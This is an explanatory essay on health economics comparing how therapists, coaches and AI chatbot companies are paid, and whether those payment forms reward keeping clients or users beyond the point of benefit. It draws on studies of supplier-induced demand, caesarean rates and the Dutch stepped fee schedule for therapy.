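# Incentives to keep clients in therapy and coaching compared with incentives to keep users of AI chatbots

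## How are therapists, coaches and chatbot companies paid?

People use psychotherapy, coaching and AI chatbots for help with personal problems. A psychotherapist treats mental distress, usually in weekly conversations. A coach helps clients work towards goals in their lives or careers and does not diagnose or treat illness. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Some, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general assistants built for tasks and questions, though some people also use them for emotional support. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are AI companions built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user. Therapists, coaches and chatbot companies can all earn more from a client who stays than from one who leaves, sometimes even when staying no longer helps. How much more they earn depends first on what the client pays for and when.

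### The price of six months of help

Ruth, a hypothetical woman in the United States, is anxious because of her divorce. She sleeps badly and dreads letters from her husband's lawyer. She wants help for six months, or 26 weeks.

A private therapist would charge Ruth about $150 a session. *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US* (Zhu, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) used the listings of 175,083 therapists in a large online directory in late 2023 and found an average cash price of $143.26. *Average cost of a psychotherapy session by state* (Barron, 2025) used billing records from a company that sells software to therapists and found an average of $139 for 2024, with insured and self-paid sessions counted together. That average had been rising by about 4% a year, and at that pace it would reach roughly $150 in 2026. Weekly sessions for six months would then cost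 Ruth $3,900.

Ruth's bill could be much higher or lower. In *Using Demand Analysis to Examine Private Practice Mental Health Providers’ Decision*, Lehrbach, Last and colleagues (2026) surveyed 326 therapists who take no insurance for at least half of their clients. These therapists, most of whom held doctorates, charged a median fee of $200, which would bring Ruth's total to $5,200. But many people stop long before a 26th session. Zhu and colleagues cite an average of 9.4 visits in 2017 among commercially insured adults who saw a therapist in their insurer's network. Nine visits at $150 would cost $1,350.

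Coaches who mainly serve private individuals charge about the same by the hour. They averaged $150 an hour in the *2023 ICF Global Coaching Study* (2023), a survey by the International Coaching Federation, the profession's largest association. The average across all coaches was $244, because executives and their employers pay more. Divorce coaches charge from $60 to a few hundred dollars an hour, according to Custody X Change's *Divorce Coaches*.

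Coaches also sell packages. *1:1 Divorce Coaching (3 months)* includes twelve one-hour video sessions for $1,500, with unlimited messages between calls and an astrological chart reading as a bonus. Ruth's six months would cost $3,000. Another coaching business, Free My Assets, charges $995 a month for three months and provides two 50-minute sessions a month. Six months there would cost $5,970, or almost $500 a session, about four times as much per session as the first package. The first coach also warns that coaching is not therapy, so Ruth would be buying help with the divorce, not treatment for her anxiety.

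The companion app costs far less. Character.AI has a free version and a subscription at $9.99 a month, or about $60 for the six months, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026). Replika's prices vary with region and promotion. App Pricing Lab, a site that tracks app prices, recorded monthly plans at $7.99 and $14.99 in March 2026, while users' reports in eesel AI's *Replika AI pricing 2026* put the Pro plan at roughly $19.99 a month or $69.99 a year. At those Pro prices, a year costs less than four months bought singly, so Ruth has a good reason to pay for twelve months even if she wants only six. ChatGPT Plus, a subscription to a general assistant, would cost her $120 for six months at the $20 a month listed in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus*.

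Ruth may well pay nothing. Rijo cites an estimate from the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% of companion-app users subscribe. Even if she subscribes, six months of any of these plans costs less than one session with the therapist.

### Forms of payment

To compare incentives, it helps to identify what triggers the next payment under each arrangement. Ruth's therapist and an hourly coach both charge $150, but a coach who sells packages needs her agreement only once every three months.

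| Form of payment | What the money buys | What brings in the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each session or treatment delivered, whatever its result | Another session |
| Salary or budget | A period of work, or a year of running a clinic | The next payday or budget year |
| Case rate | A whole course of treatment for one patient, however many sessions it takes | A new patient |
| Prepaid package | A set number of sessions or months, bought in advance | The sale of another package |
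| Flat subscription | Access for a month or a year, however heavy the use | A renewal date that passes without a cancellation |
| Advertising | An advertiser's chance to reach the user | Another advertisement shown or clicked |
| Outcome-based payment | A measured result, for all or part of the fee | A result that meets the agreed measure |

Private therapists are mostly paid a fee for each session. Insurance changes who pays and how much, but insurers usually pay per session too. Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, pays an average of $82.77 per session, compared with a cash price of $143.26, according to Zhu and colleagues. Insured clients pay only their share of the price, so cost gives them less reason to stop. About a third of the therapists in the directory took no insurance, so their clients pay the full price.

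A salaried therapist in a public clinic earns the same whether a client comes eight times or thirty. Some clinics run on a fixed yearly budget. Others bill an insurer for every session their salaried staff deliver, which gives their managers a financial reason to want clients to return that the therapists don't have. Under capitation, which is similar to a fixed budget, the provider receives a set sum for each enrolled person per month or year, whether or not that person seeks care.

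Under a case rate, the clinic might receive $1,200 for treating Ruth's anxiety, however many sessions she attends. A prepaid coaching package also brings in nothing extra per session, but when it runs out the coach has to sell again. Paying in instalments makes little difference. Free My Assets spreads its price over three months, but the client commits to all three at the start.

Unlike the face-to-face services in Ruth's example, a subscription takes the next payment without any decision from her. She pays her therapist again only if she turns up, whereas Character.AI's $94.99 annual plan renews every year until she cancels, according to Adi's *Character AI pricing in 2026*. The app also shows advertisements in the middle of free users' chats but none to subscribers, so the company can earn from Ruth whether or not she subscribes. Replika, in addition, sells packs of "gems", its virtual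 currency, for $0.99 to $19.99 each, which is closer to fee-for-service.

Outcome-based payment requires more preparation than the other payment methods. Before any payment, the payer and the provider must agree on what to measure, such as a specified drop in score on an anxiety questionnaire, when to measure it, and who will do so.

Incentives also depend on whether the person receiving help is the one paying for it. In the International Coaching Federation's survey, coaches said that on average 57% of their clients had a sponsor, meaning that someone else, often an employer, paid the fee. A sponsor can refuse to renew a contract even if the client enjoys the coaching. Advertisers are further removed than sponsors, because they pay for the user's attention and have no particular interest in whether the user's anxiety lifts.

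### Why therapy is a credence good

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it she needed. After a car repair, for example, a driver can tell that the engine runs again, but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part or could have cleaned it.

Therapy has the same property. Suppose that in the fifth month Ruth starts to sleep through the night. The reason may be the sessions, the passing of time, the signed settlement or a new flat. People also tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and some of them would have improved anyway. Ruth cannot know how she would have felt if she had stopped after ten sessions. If she is still anxious in the fifth month, she cannot tell whether she needs more of the same therapy, a different therapy, or none.

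Ruth's therapist both advises her on how much therapy to have and sells it to her. The therapist is often unsure how much she needs too, since no blood test shows when a course of therapy is complete. A scrupulous therapist and a greedy one could both recommend ten more sessions in the same words, and an outsider who read the notes might not be able to tell which was which.

Ruth can tell whether her therapist listens, remembers what she said last week and starts on time, and she knows whether she feels better than in January, but she cannot easily judge how many sessions she needs. It is also hard to judge how much is enough for some coaching and some uses of a chatbot, though not all. If Ruth hires a coach to get her divorce papers filed by March, she can see in March whether they are filed. If she asks ChatGPT to explain a clause in the settlement, her lawyer can check the answer. But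 if she talks to it at midnight because she cannot sleep, it is as hard for her to know how many such nights do her good as it is with therapy sessions.

A credence good makes supplier-induced demand possible. This is demand for care that a client accepts on the advice of a provider who profits from it, but would have declined if fully informed. Suppose Ruth's therapist suggests two sessions a week instead of one, and Ruth agrees. If she would have declined with the therapist's knowledge, the therapist has induced the demand, even if unintentionally. Otherwise, it is ordinary demand. Extra sessions that Ruth asks for against the therapist's advice don't count as induced, even if they do her no good.

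This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a fully informed Ruth would have chosen. Researchers have to infer induced demand indirectly, such as from how treatment changes when payment changes. Economists still disagree about how common induced demand is.

### Retention, engagement and the length of a conversation

Retention is the share of clients or users who remain after a given time, and churn is the share who have left. If 100 people subscribe to an app in January and 40 of them still pay in July, its six-month retention is 40% and its churn is 60%. A company can also count everyone who still opens the app, paying or not, and get quite a different number, so a retention figure means little unless the reader knows who was counted. Engagement is how much a person uses a service, measured in sessions, messages or minutes.

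Neither number measures benefit. Therapists have good reasons to want clients to stay, since a client who quits after two sessions may leave before the treatment can work. But retention can also be high because clients keep coming months after they finished their useful work.

People easily confuse longer conversations, more frequent use and longer paying relationships. Ruth, for example, might talk to her companion app for ninety minutes in an evening instead of twenty, open it every night instead of only on Sundays, or still be paying for her subscription in December when she had meant to stop in June.

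The form of payment determines whether a provider earns more from longer sessions, more frequent sessions or customers who stay longer. A therapist who charges a fixed price per session earns nothing extra when one runs over by ten minutes, but a second weekly appointment doubles the income from that client. A flat subscription brings in more only when the customer stays subscribed longer. Someone who talks to Character.AI for three hours a night and cancels after three weeks has paid $9.99, while someone who opens it twice a month but forgets to cancel for two years has paid about $240. Advertising brings in more when people use the chatbot longer or more often, because the company has more chances to show them advertisements.

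Rijo describes the "depth and duration" of the relationship as the commercial metric for companion apps. Depth and duration may well go together, since people who use an app every day probably cancel less often. But an experiment in which a chatbot's replies lengthen conversations does not show that they also lengthen subscriptions.

Incentives alone don't show how people or companies behave, because they can resist an incentive or face stronger pressures from elsewhere. A 27th session would earn Ruth's therapist another $150, but the therapist may think Ruth is well, or may have a waiting list. A fee schedule is also an unreliable guide to what therapists do. In the survey by Lehrbach and colleagues, 65% of therapists offered reduced fees to some clients, and the lowest fee averaged about $88, compared with a usual fee of about $212. That could be generosity or a sensible way to fill an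 empty hour.

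## When does a provider earn more if the client stays?

Ruth's therapist has two reasons to care how long she stays: the sessions may help her, and they bring in money. Health economists combine both reasons in one formula. *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) developed it when Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, began to pay hospitals a fixed sum per patient based on diagnosis. In that version, a doctor weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit. *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca, 2014) adapted the formula to self-employed providers in the Netherlands, who keep the profit themselves.

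### A formula for when to stop

The provider chooses the length of treatment, x, that makes this sum as large as possible:

B(x) + a · profit(x)

Here x is the number of sessions, and B(x) is their total benefit to the client in dollars, as she would value it if she knew everything the therapist knows. Early sessions usually help most, so B rises steeply at first and then flattens. It eventually falls because sessions that no longer help still take up her time. Profit(x) is the provider's revenue minus costs, including the free time the provider gives up.

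The weight a is how much the provider values a dollar of profit relative to a dollar of benefit to the client. A provider with a = 0 ignores profit, and one with a = 1 values the two equally. Ellis and McGuire put the weight on benefit instead, so their number is 1 divided by a. They thought doctors would probably give the hospital's finances too much weight, which corresponds to an a above 1.

One more session changes the client's benefit by B′(x), adds c to the provider's costs and may or may not add revenue. The provider does best to stop when these changes cancel out:

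B′(x) + a · (extra revenue − c) = 0

Under fee-for-service, the extra revenue is the fee, p, so the rule becomes B′(x) = −a(p − c). If the fee is higher than the cost and the provider gives any weight to profit, the right-hand side is negative, so the provider continues past the point where sessions stop helping.

Under a case rate, the provider earns nothing extra for another session, and the rule becomes B′(x) = ac. Treatment stops while another session would still have helped a little, which can be sensible because the session also costs something. At a = 1, treatment stops where the benefit of another session equals its cost, which economists call efficient.

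Under a flat subscription, the case-rate rule applies to messages within a month the user has already paid for, with c as the cost of a message. The fee-for-service rule applies to the number of months. The company earns most when users subscribe for many months and send few messages in each, unless sending more messages leads them to stay subscribed longer.

An invented example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose Ruth's first session is worth $285 to her and each later one is worth $15 less than the one before. The twentieth session is then worth nothing to her, and any after that leave her worse off. Each session costs the therapist $90 in time and overheads.

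| Weight on profit (a) | Sessions under fee-for-service at $150 | Sessions under a case rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 17 |
| 1 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 8 |

The efficient number of sessions is 14, because the fourteenth session is worth $90 to Ruth and costs $90 to provide. A therapist on a case rate stops at 14 only if a is exactly 1. Under fee-for-service, every therapist in the table who cares at all about profit provides more than 20 sessions, which is overtreatment.

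If Ruth knew all this and paid her own bill, she would stop after ten sessions, since the eleventh is worth $135 to her and costs $150. In the formula, the therapist decides the number of sessions because Ellis and McGuire assumed that patients are fully insured and accept whatever the doctor prescribes. Ruth is not fully insured, and she stays past the tenth session only because she cannot see B, so the extra sessions are supplier-induced demand.

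Under the stopping rule, the size of the case rate doesn't affect when treatment ends, but it does affect whom the therapist wants to treat. At $1,200, the therapist would lose $60 on Ruth's 14 sessions but earn $660 on a client who needed only six. Ellis and McGuire therefore proposed a mixed payment, with a smaller fixed sum plus part of the cost of each session. If the payer covered half the cost, or $45 a session, a therapist with a = 2 would go from eight sessions back up to 14. The mixed payment would also shrink the profit on easy clients and the loss on difficult ones. But the payer has to estimate a, which nobody can observe directly and which surely differs from one therapist to the next.

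Dutch self-employed providers were paid under another kind of mixture. Their fee stayed flat over a range of treatment times and then jumped, so Douven and colleagues expected them to behave as if on a case rate between jumps and to prolong treatment when a jump was near. Salaried staff's income did not depend on the length of a treatment, and the researchers expected them to stop somewhere between the point where a self-employed provider on a flat fee would stop and the peak of B.

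A therapist may prolong treatment because they overestimate its benefit, rather than out of greed. In *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock in mental health care*, Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2021) replaced the client's true benefit in the formula with the provider's estimate of it. If Ruth's therapist cares nothing for money but overestimates the benefit of every session by $90, the therapist will stop at 26 sessions, later than a colleague who judges the benefit correctly and gives profit the same weight as Ruth's welfare. Better information would help this therapist's clients, but a new payment scheme might not.

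### The empty hour

The cost c is hard to estimate for a therapist because much of it is the value of what else the therapist could have done with the hour. Suppose Ruth has recovered but would like to keep coming at $150 a week. If her hour would otherwise go unfilled, the therapist gains almost all of the $150 by keeping her, since the office rent is due anyway. If another client is waiting and would pay the same, the therapist gains little by keeping Ruth except avoiding the work of getting to know someone new.

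Most practices probably lie somewhere in between. If Ruth leaves and the therapist needs three weeks to fill her hour, the therapist loses $450, whether Ruth would have stayed another month or another two years. If nobody ever fills the hour, the therapist loses $150 for every week Ruth would have stayed.

Taxi drivers face the same calculation. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of the theory of credence goods, points out that a driver who takes a detour at rush hour loses fares from other waiting passengers, but loses almost nothing when the streets are quiet. A stranger to the city therefore has more reason to worry about detours at quiet times.

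If a client who pays the full fee is waiting, c in the formula rises to equal p. The difference p − c is then zero, and the therapist stops at Ruth's twentieth session whatever the value of a. A therapist who also cares about the person waiting would stop sooner. If the new client's benefits follow the same pattern as Ruth's, the new client's first session is worth $285, while Ruth's twentieth is worth nothing. The formula leaves out the new client's benefits because it covers only one client at a time.

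A full diary can also give a therapist a reason to end therapy too early. Suppose Ruth pays a reduced fee of $90 and the person waiting would pay $150. Each further session with Ruth costs the therapist $60 in lost income, and at a = 1 the best stopping point falls to 16 sessions, when she is still improving. The economist Winand Emons described how doctors with fixed capacity may provide unnecessary treatment to fill idle hours, or leave out necessary treatment when they have too many patients and other work pays better. He concluded that plain fee-for-service gives the wrong incentives and that insurers can correct them by limiting the quantity of treatment they pay for.

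Empty hours lower c, and a therapist who has just lost several clients may also care more about money. Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet allowed for this by letting the weight on profit rise as income falls. Both effects should lengthen treatment when business is slack, but Douven and colleagues found that self-employed Dutch providers barely lengthened treatment after losing about a fifth of their patients.

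A chatbot company can take on new users without losing existing ones, so a user's departure doesn't make room for someone else. Computing power can run short at busy times, but the company can usually rent more, whereas a therapist has a limited number of hours. A popular therapist can give a recovered client's place to someone new, and so has almost no financial reason to keep that client. Keeping a subscriber for another month costs a chatbot company only the computing for that person's messages, however many others want to sign up, so even a popular company has a financial reason to keep every subscriber.

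### When more messages mean more money

A therapist makes decisions for each client individually, while staff at a chatbot company mostly make design choices that apply to all users, such as how long replies are or whether they end with a question. Whether a design that encourages more use earns more depends on how it affects renewals and how much the messages cost the company.

The figures in this example are invented. A user pays $20 a month. If she sends 400 messages a month, her chance of renewing at the end of each month is 0.85, so on average she pays for 6.7 months (1/(1 − 0.85)) and the company takes in $133. If she sends 1,000 messages a month, her chance of renewing is 0.90, so on average she pays for ten months and the company takes in $200.

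The heavier use brings in an extra $67, but the company also has to answer many more messages. Over her whole subscription, the lighter user sends about 2,667 and the heavier user sends 10,000. The $67 works out to about 0.9 cents for each of the 7,333 extra messages, so the company earns more from the heavier user only if a message costs less than that to answer.

In general, with a monthly price F, m messages a month, a cost of k per message and a renewal chance of r, the expected profit from one subscriber is:

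(F − k · m) / (1 − r)

| Cost of one message | Profit at 400 messages a month | Profit at 1,000 messages a month | Gain from heavier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents | $128 | $180 | $52 |
| 0.5 cents | $120 | $150 | $30 |
| 1 cent | $107 | $100 | −$7 |
| 2 cents | $80 | $0 | −$80 |

The company has less reason to limit use as the cost per message falls. At two cents a message, the heavier user's messages use up her entire subscription fee, so the company has good reason to cap use or raise the price. At 0.2 cents, even a small improvement in renewals pays for many extra messages.

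The example assumes that the extra messages cause the extra renewals. If heavy users renew more often only because they liked the app more to begin with, getting a less keen user to send more messages raises the company's costs without keeping her any longer. At 0.5 cents a message, moving a user from 400 to 1,000 messages is profitable only if it raises her chance of renewing from 0.85 to above 0.875. For that to happen, use itself would have to cause more than half of the difference in renewal between light and heavy users. If it caused none of the difference, the company would earn $20 less per subscriber. Among subscribers equally likely to renew, those who never use the app are the most profitable.

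Advertising can make heavier use profitable. If the company also earns 0.5 cents per message from advertisements shown to subscribers, the break-even cost per message rises by the same amount, from 0.9 to 1.4 cents. At a cost of one cent per message, the company then gains $30 from heavier use instead of losing $7.

When advertising brings in more per message than the message costs, longer conversations increase profit even if they don't affect renewals. If a message costs 0.5 cents and brings in 0.8 cents from advertising, the company earns 0.3 cents on it. A subscriber who goes from 400 to 1,000 messages a month but still leaves after 6.7 months then earns the company an extra $12. A free user earns the company $8 over 6.7 months at 400 messages a month, or $30 over ten months at 1,000. If advertising brings in less than a message costs, the company loses money on every message a free user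 sends, and it gains only if she subscribes or writes less.

### Cures and maintenance

The formula assumes that every session provides more of the same service, but sometimes a provider can choose between ending a problem and keeping it in check. Taylor (1995), in *The Economics of Breakdowns, Checkups, and Cures*, modelled this with a durable good that is healthy, diseased or permanently broken. The owner needs an expert to tell whether the good is healthy or diseased, and the expert can also cure the disease before the good breaks.

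According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, experts in Taylor's model who announce their prices in advance charge one flat price equal to the expected cost of treatment. The price works as insurance. Suppose two in three anxious clients need ten sessions and one in three needs 20, and each session costs the therapist $90. The average cost is $1,200. A therapist who charges everyone $1,200 gains nothing by telling a client that her case is severe, because she pays the same either way. Each unnecessary session costs the therapist $90, so the therapist keeps more of the fee if the client recovers quickly.

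The arrangement has two weaknesses. Clients with mild problems pay $300 more than their treatment costs, so a rival could draw them away by offering short courses for $1,000, at least if a second opinion is cheap. The remaining clients would then have to pay the full $1,800. The therapist could also give everyone ten sessions and save $900 on each severe case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer rule this out by assuming liability, meaning that an expert cannot provide the cheap treatment to a client who needs the expensive one. Such a rule would be at least as hard to enforce in therapy as in medicine, where they admit that courts would struggle because a good treatment can fail by chance and nobody can prove whether a patient is still in pain.

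They add that without liability, the experts in Taylor's model would cure only to win repeat business. But repeat business can also be a reason not to cure. In *Verifiability and Fraud in a Dynamic Credence Goods Market*, Hu and Lin (2018) studied a customer who returns to the same expert whenever her durable good breaks down. The expert can sell a cheap treatment or an expensive one. The cheap treatment fully repairs a minor fault but only relieves the symptoms of a major one, so the good soon breaks down again. The customer sees which treatment she gets but not which fault she had.

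In models where the customer comes only once, the expert can be trusted if both treatments carry the same profit margin, because the expert then has no financial reason to prefer either. Hu and Lin showed that this fails when the customer comes back. An expert who cures the major fault loses the future repairs that mere relief would have brought in, so the cure needs a higher margin to make up for the lost profit. Hu and Lin also proved that fully honest advice is never an equilibrium in their model, because the expert can always gain by departing from it.

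But experts don't always withhold the cure. A customer who suspects that cheap relief will lead to more bills is willing to pay less for it, which pushes the expert towards the expensive treatment, sometimes when the customer doesn't need it. Hu and Lin found that experts can treat too little or too much. The customer in their paper also becomes more confident that the expert fixed the good if it runs for a long time after a repair. Ruth would learn less this way, because her anxiety also rises and falls with the divorce.

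A long-term contract could make curing a client more profitable than keeping her in treatment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a clinic charges Ruth $120 a month for three years and provides whatever care she needs, with each session costing the clinic $90. It can cure her in 14 sessions over four months, or keep her anxiety bearable with one session a month for all three years. If she pays for all 36 months, the clinic is left with $3,060 if it cures her and $1,080 if it doesn't, and the sooner it cures her, the more it earns.

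Suppose Ruth can cancel and does so as soon as she is well. After four months she has paid $480, but the cure has cost the clinic $1,260, so it loses $780. Maintenance still earns it $1,080. The monthly fee and the treatments are the same as before, but the clinic now earns more if she never fully recovers. A flat fee rewards a cure only if the client, or someone else on her behalf, keeps paying after she recovers.

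Contracts that tie clients in can reduce the clients' own effort. Hu and Lin noted that a customer with a full warranty may take less care of what she owns, and the same is true of Taylor's flat price. A client with unlimited therapy might likewise do less of the practice between sessions on which some treatments depend. Taylor suggested contracts that run over several periods, or prices that the expert sets only after seeing how well the owner has looked after the good. The second option seems unlikely to suit therapy, where it could mean charging a client more for skipping breathing exercises.

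Chatbot subscriptions resemble the contract that Ruth can cancel, and their low running costs give the provider even less financial reason to cure the client. The clinic saves $90 for every session that a recovered client no longer needs. If a user sends 400 messages a month at 0.5 cents each, a chatbot company saves at most $2 a month when she no longer needs to talk. If she cancels because she feels better, the company loses the $18 a month it earned from her. With the renewal chance of 0.85 from the earlier example, that is an expected loss of $102 in future profit.

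The company could earn this back if recovered users recommend it to others. A new subscriber is worth $120 in the same example, so 100 recovered users would have to bring in 85 new ones between them. The company could also keep a recovered user by being useful for something else. Ruth might keep paying for a general assistant that helps with her work long after she stops asking it about the divorce. A companion app that she opened only because she was lonely has less to offer her when she no longer feels lonely.

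## Do clinicians give more treatment when it pays more?

The formula for when to stop predicts that providers who give any weight to profit will treat clients more when extra treatment pays more. Economists have tested this mostly on surgeons and obstetricians, because hospitals keep good records of operations and births. Psychotherapists have been studied less, and the most detailed studies come from the Netherlands, where a therapist's fee jumped once treatment passed a fixed number of minutes.

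### Operations and births

Places with more surgeons have more operations. Fuchs (1978), in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, compared 22 areas of the United States and estimated that 10% more surgeons per head led to about 3% more operations. Surgeons with spare time may have persuaded more people to have surgery, but surgeons may also move to places where more people want operations. Having more surgeons nearby also reduces travel and waiting, so more patients may choose surgery without being persuaded.

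Fuchs tried to rule out these other explanations. He argued that travel time matters little to someone deciding on a hospital operation. New surgeons weren't working through a backlog either, since the average surgeon did 150 to 200 operations a year and could have done 400 to 500. Surgeons might also move to areas where demand is already high, so he predicted the number of surgeons in each area partly from its hotel and motel receipts. Surgeons tend to settle where people like to go on holiday, and living somewhere pleasant shouldn't by itself make people need more operations. Areas predicted to have more surgeons still had more operations.

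Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, applied the same kind of method to births. Obstetricians can persuade patients to have a caesarean but have little influence on whether they have a baby, so the study should have found almost no effect. Instead, it found apparent evidence that more doctors cause more births. Dranove and Wehner attributed this partly to the variables used to predict where doctors settle, which failed to separate supply from demand, and partly to patients crossing a boundary to give birth. Fuchs had also worried about patients crossing boundaries, and estimated that people living outside the cities had about 30% of their operations in the cities.

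For psychiatrists, comparisons between places didn't even point towards inducement. Frank (1984), in *Pricing and Location of Physician Services in Mental Health*, used data from the 50 American states in the 1970s and concluded that the market for psychiatrists worked much like any competitive market. When their fees rose by 1%, demand fell by between 0.9% and 2.2%, depending on the model. Insurance covered mental health care less generously than physical care at the time, so patients had good reason to notice the price. Frank also warned that either competition or inducement could explain most of the patterns economists had found between the number of doctors and their fees.

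Economists therefore turned to events that changed doctors' income but not their patients' needs. Ma, Norton and Lee explain in *Mind the information gap* that a good test needs a large outside shock to income and two treatments that can replace each other but pay differently. Childbirth meets both conditions. American obstetricians lost business in the 1970s because women were having fewer children, and a caesarean paid about 40% more than a vaginal birth while often taking less time.

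Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, compared states and found that a 10% fall in the birth rate went with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. Ma and colleagues cite the study with a lower figure of 0.6 points, but the effect was modest either way. The national caesarean rate more than tripled from 5.5% between 1970 and 1982, and Gruber and Owings attributed between 16% and 32% of the increase to pressure on doctors' incomes. Other explanations include fear of lawsuits and new machines for monitoring the baby.

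A change in fees is harder to interpret than a loss of patients. If the fee for a caesarean falls, doctors earn less from each operation, which is a reason to do fewer, but they also have a reason to do more to make up for the lost income. In *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jonathan Gruber and his co-authors suggest that the loss of income matters more to doctors who depend heavily on one payer, as some do on Medicare. Medicaid patients usually make up a small part of a doctor's practice, so lower Medicaid fees led to fewer caesareans.

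The size of that effect is in doubt. Gruber and his co-authors estimated that paying an extra $100 for a caesarean raised the rate among Medicaid patients by 0.7 percentage points. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, a replication with the same data, attributed much of this increase to trends that coincided with the fee changes, and put the effect at about one percentage point for every $1,000.

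Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb found a much stronger response in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (2014). They studied a 1997 reform that redrew Medicare's payment regions, raising fees in some places and lowering them in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care. The response was strongest for treatments that patients can postpone or do without, such as cataract surgery. The effects on health appeared small, though the estimates were imprecise. In separate work, they found that fee cuts led surgeons to spend more hours on patients and invest less in their own skills and practices. Lower fees may therefore not always mean less care, although hours are not the same as services billed.

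Supplier-induced demand is defined by comparison with what a fully informed patient would have chosen, which none of these studies measured. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, came closer by studying mothers who were doctors. They compared 3,286 first births to doctors in California with more than half a million first births in other educated families. After adjusting for age, health and other differences, they found the doctors' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points, or 7%, lower. The whole gap came from operations that the obstetrician recommended after labour had begun, when guidelines are often vague and a patient can't easily get a second opinion.

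Johnson and Rehavi then compared two kinds of hospital. Most Californian hospitals and obstetricians earned more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth. One group of hospitals had the opposite incentive because it belonged to an insurer, which bore the cost of surgery and paid nearly all its doctors a salary. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate about five percentage points lower in the insurer's hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both, which in the insurer's hospitals was roughly three points higher than the other mothers' rate. If the rate among doctors was about right, obstetricians operated on other mothers too often in most hospitals and too rarely in the insurer's.

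Doctors differ from other patients in more than their knowledge, and families choose their insurer. But in Texas a gap of 6.5% remained when Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers with the same obstetrician. The gap was also much larger for doctors whose speciality was related to childbirth than for others, such as geriatricians, who presumably have the same standing in a hospital but less relevant knowledge. Mothers who were doctors, and their babies, also had fewer complications.

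Three Californian hospitals removed the difference in pay between caesarean and vaginal births by accepting one flat fee for both. Caesareans among low-risk first-time mothers fell by 20% in less than a year, according to *Assessing social values for California's efforts to reduce the overuse of unnecessary medical care*. The hospitals also began showing doctors their own caesarean rates and ran a programme to improve quality, so the flat fee may explain only part of the fall.

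### A fee that rose in steps

Unlike an obstetrician, who chooses once between two procedures, a therapist decides every week whether to continue treatment. Under the Dutch fee schedule, continuing paid far more in some weeks than in others.

From 2008 self-employed psychologists and psychiatrists in the Netherlands received one fee for each treatment episode, which could last up to a year. The fee depended on how many minutes the provider recorded, including time for preparation and paperwork. It rose at 250, 800, 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 minutes and stayed flat in between. For depression, the average fees from 2008 to 2010 were:

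| Minutes recorded | Fee | Gain from reaching this band |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 799 | €1,038 | – |
| 800 to 1,799 | €2,050 | €1,012 |
| 1,800 to 2,999 | €3,703 | €1,653 |
| 3,000 to 5,999 | €6,374 | €2,671 |

A provider who stopped at 2,900 minutes received €3,703, while one who continued for another 100 minutes received €6,374. That is an average of €1.28 per minute for the first 2,900 minutes and €26.71 per minute for the next 100.

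Douven and colleagues (2014) examined 1.4 million treatments from those three years. Self-employed providers delivered about 236,000 of them, and large institutions, which ran on yearly budgets and paid their staff salaries, delivered the rest. The institutions recorded their minutes in the same way, but the steps had no effect on their income. Their records therefore give a good idea of how long treatment lasts when nobody gains by reaching a threshold.

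In the institutions, treatment lengths formed a smooth curve, with many treatments lasting several hundred minutes and steadily fewer lasting longer. Among the self-employed, few treatments ended just before a threshold and a great many ended just after it, a pattern economists call bunching. There is no clinical reason for depression treatment to end just after the 800th minute, so the fee is by far the most likely cause.

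To estimate how many treatments providers had prolonged, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the self-employed providers' records. They assumed that every extra treatment just after a threshold would otherwise have ended shortly before it. By this estimate, the providers extended about 11% to 13% of treatments past a threshold, which raised costs by 7% to 8%. Most of these extensions were at the 800- and 1,800-minute thresholds. The reward was larger at 3,000 minutes, but few treatments came near that length, and the effect there was too small to distinguish from chance.

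On average, a treatment that crossed a threshold in this way grew by about 200 minutes, or three or four extra sessions if the provider spent all of that time with the patient. The thresholds added several sessions for about one in eight patients of self-employed providers and none for most of them.

Between thresholds, the schedule worked like a case rate and gave the self-employed a reason to stop treatment. Apart from the bunching, Douven and colleagues found that the self-employed treated similar patients for about 2% to 6% less time than the institutions did, which lowered costs by 3% to 5%. These savings offset only part of the cost of the bunching. Among comparable patients with depression, the thresholds added €157 to the average treatment and the shorter durations saved €37, so the self-employed were €120, or about 6%, more expensive than the institutions would have been on the same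 fees.

The saving is much less certain than the bunching. Across all patients with depression, self-employed clinicians appeared to give about 19% less treatment than institutions, but mostly because the institutions saw sicker people. Among adults with similar symptoms and similar care, the difference shrank to 2%, and these patients may still have differed in ways that the records don't capture. Shorter treatment also isn't necessarily a gain, since some patients may have needed more.

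Overstated treatment times could also explain the bunching. Providers kept their own time records, and some may have written down 800 minutes after working 770. The insurer would then have overpaid, but the patient would not have had unnecessary sessions. Until 2014 insurers learned only which band a treatment fell into, so they could not see how many treatments ended just above the band's lower edge. Douven and colleagues assumed that providers recorded their time correctly, but noted that this kind of scheme invites fraud.

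Ruth's therapist is paid $150 per session. Because every extra session pays the same, a therapist who kept clients on for the money would leave no clusters in the records. The Dutch schedule paid in larger steps, so the same motive showed up as clusters. Douven and colleagues couldn't tell whether large steps lead to more overtreatment than a fee per session, because they had no data from before 2008, when self-employed Dutch providers were paid per session.

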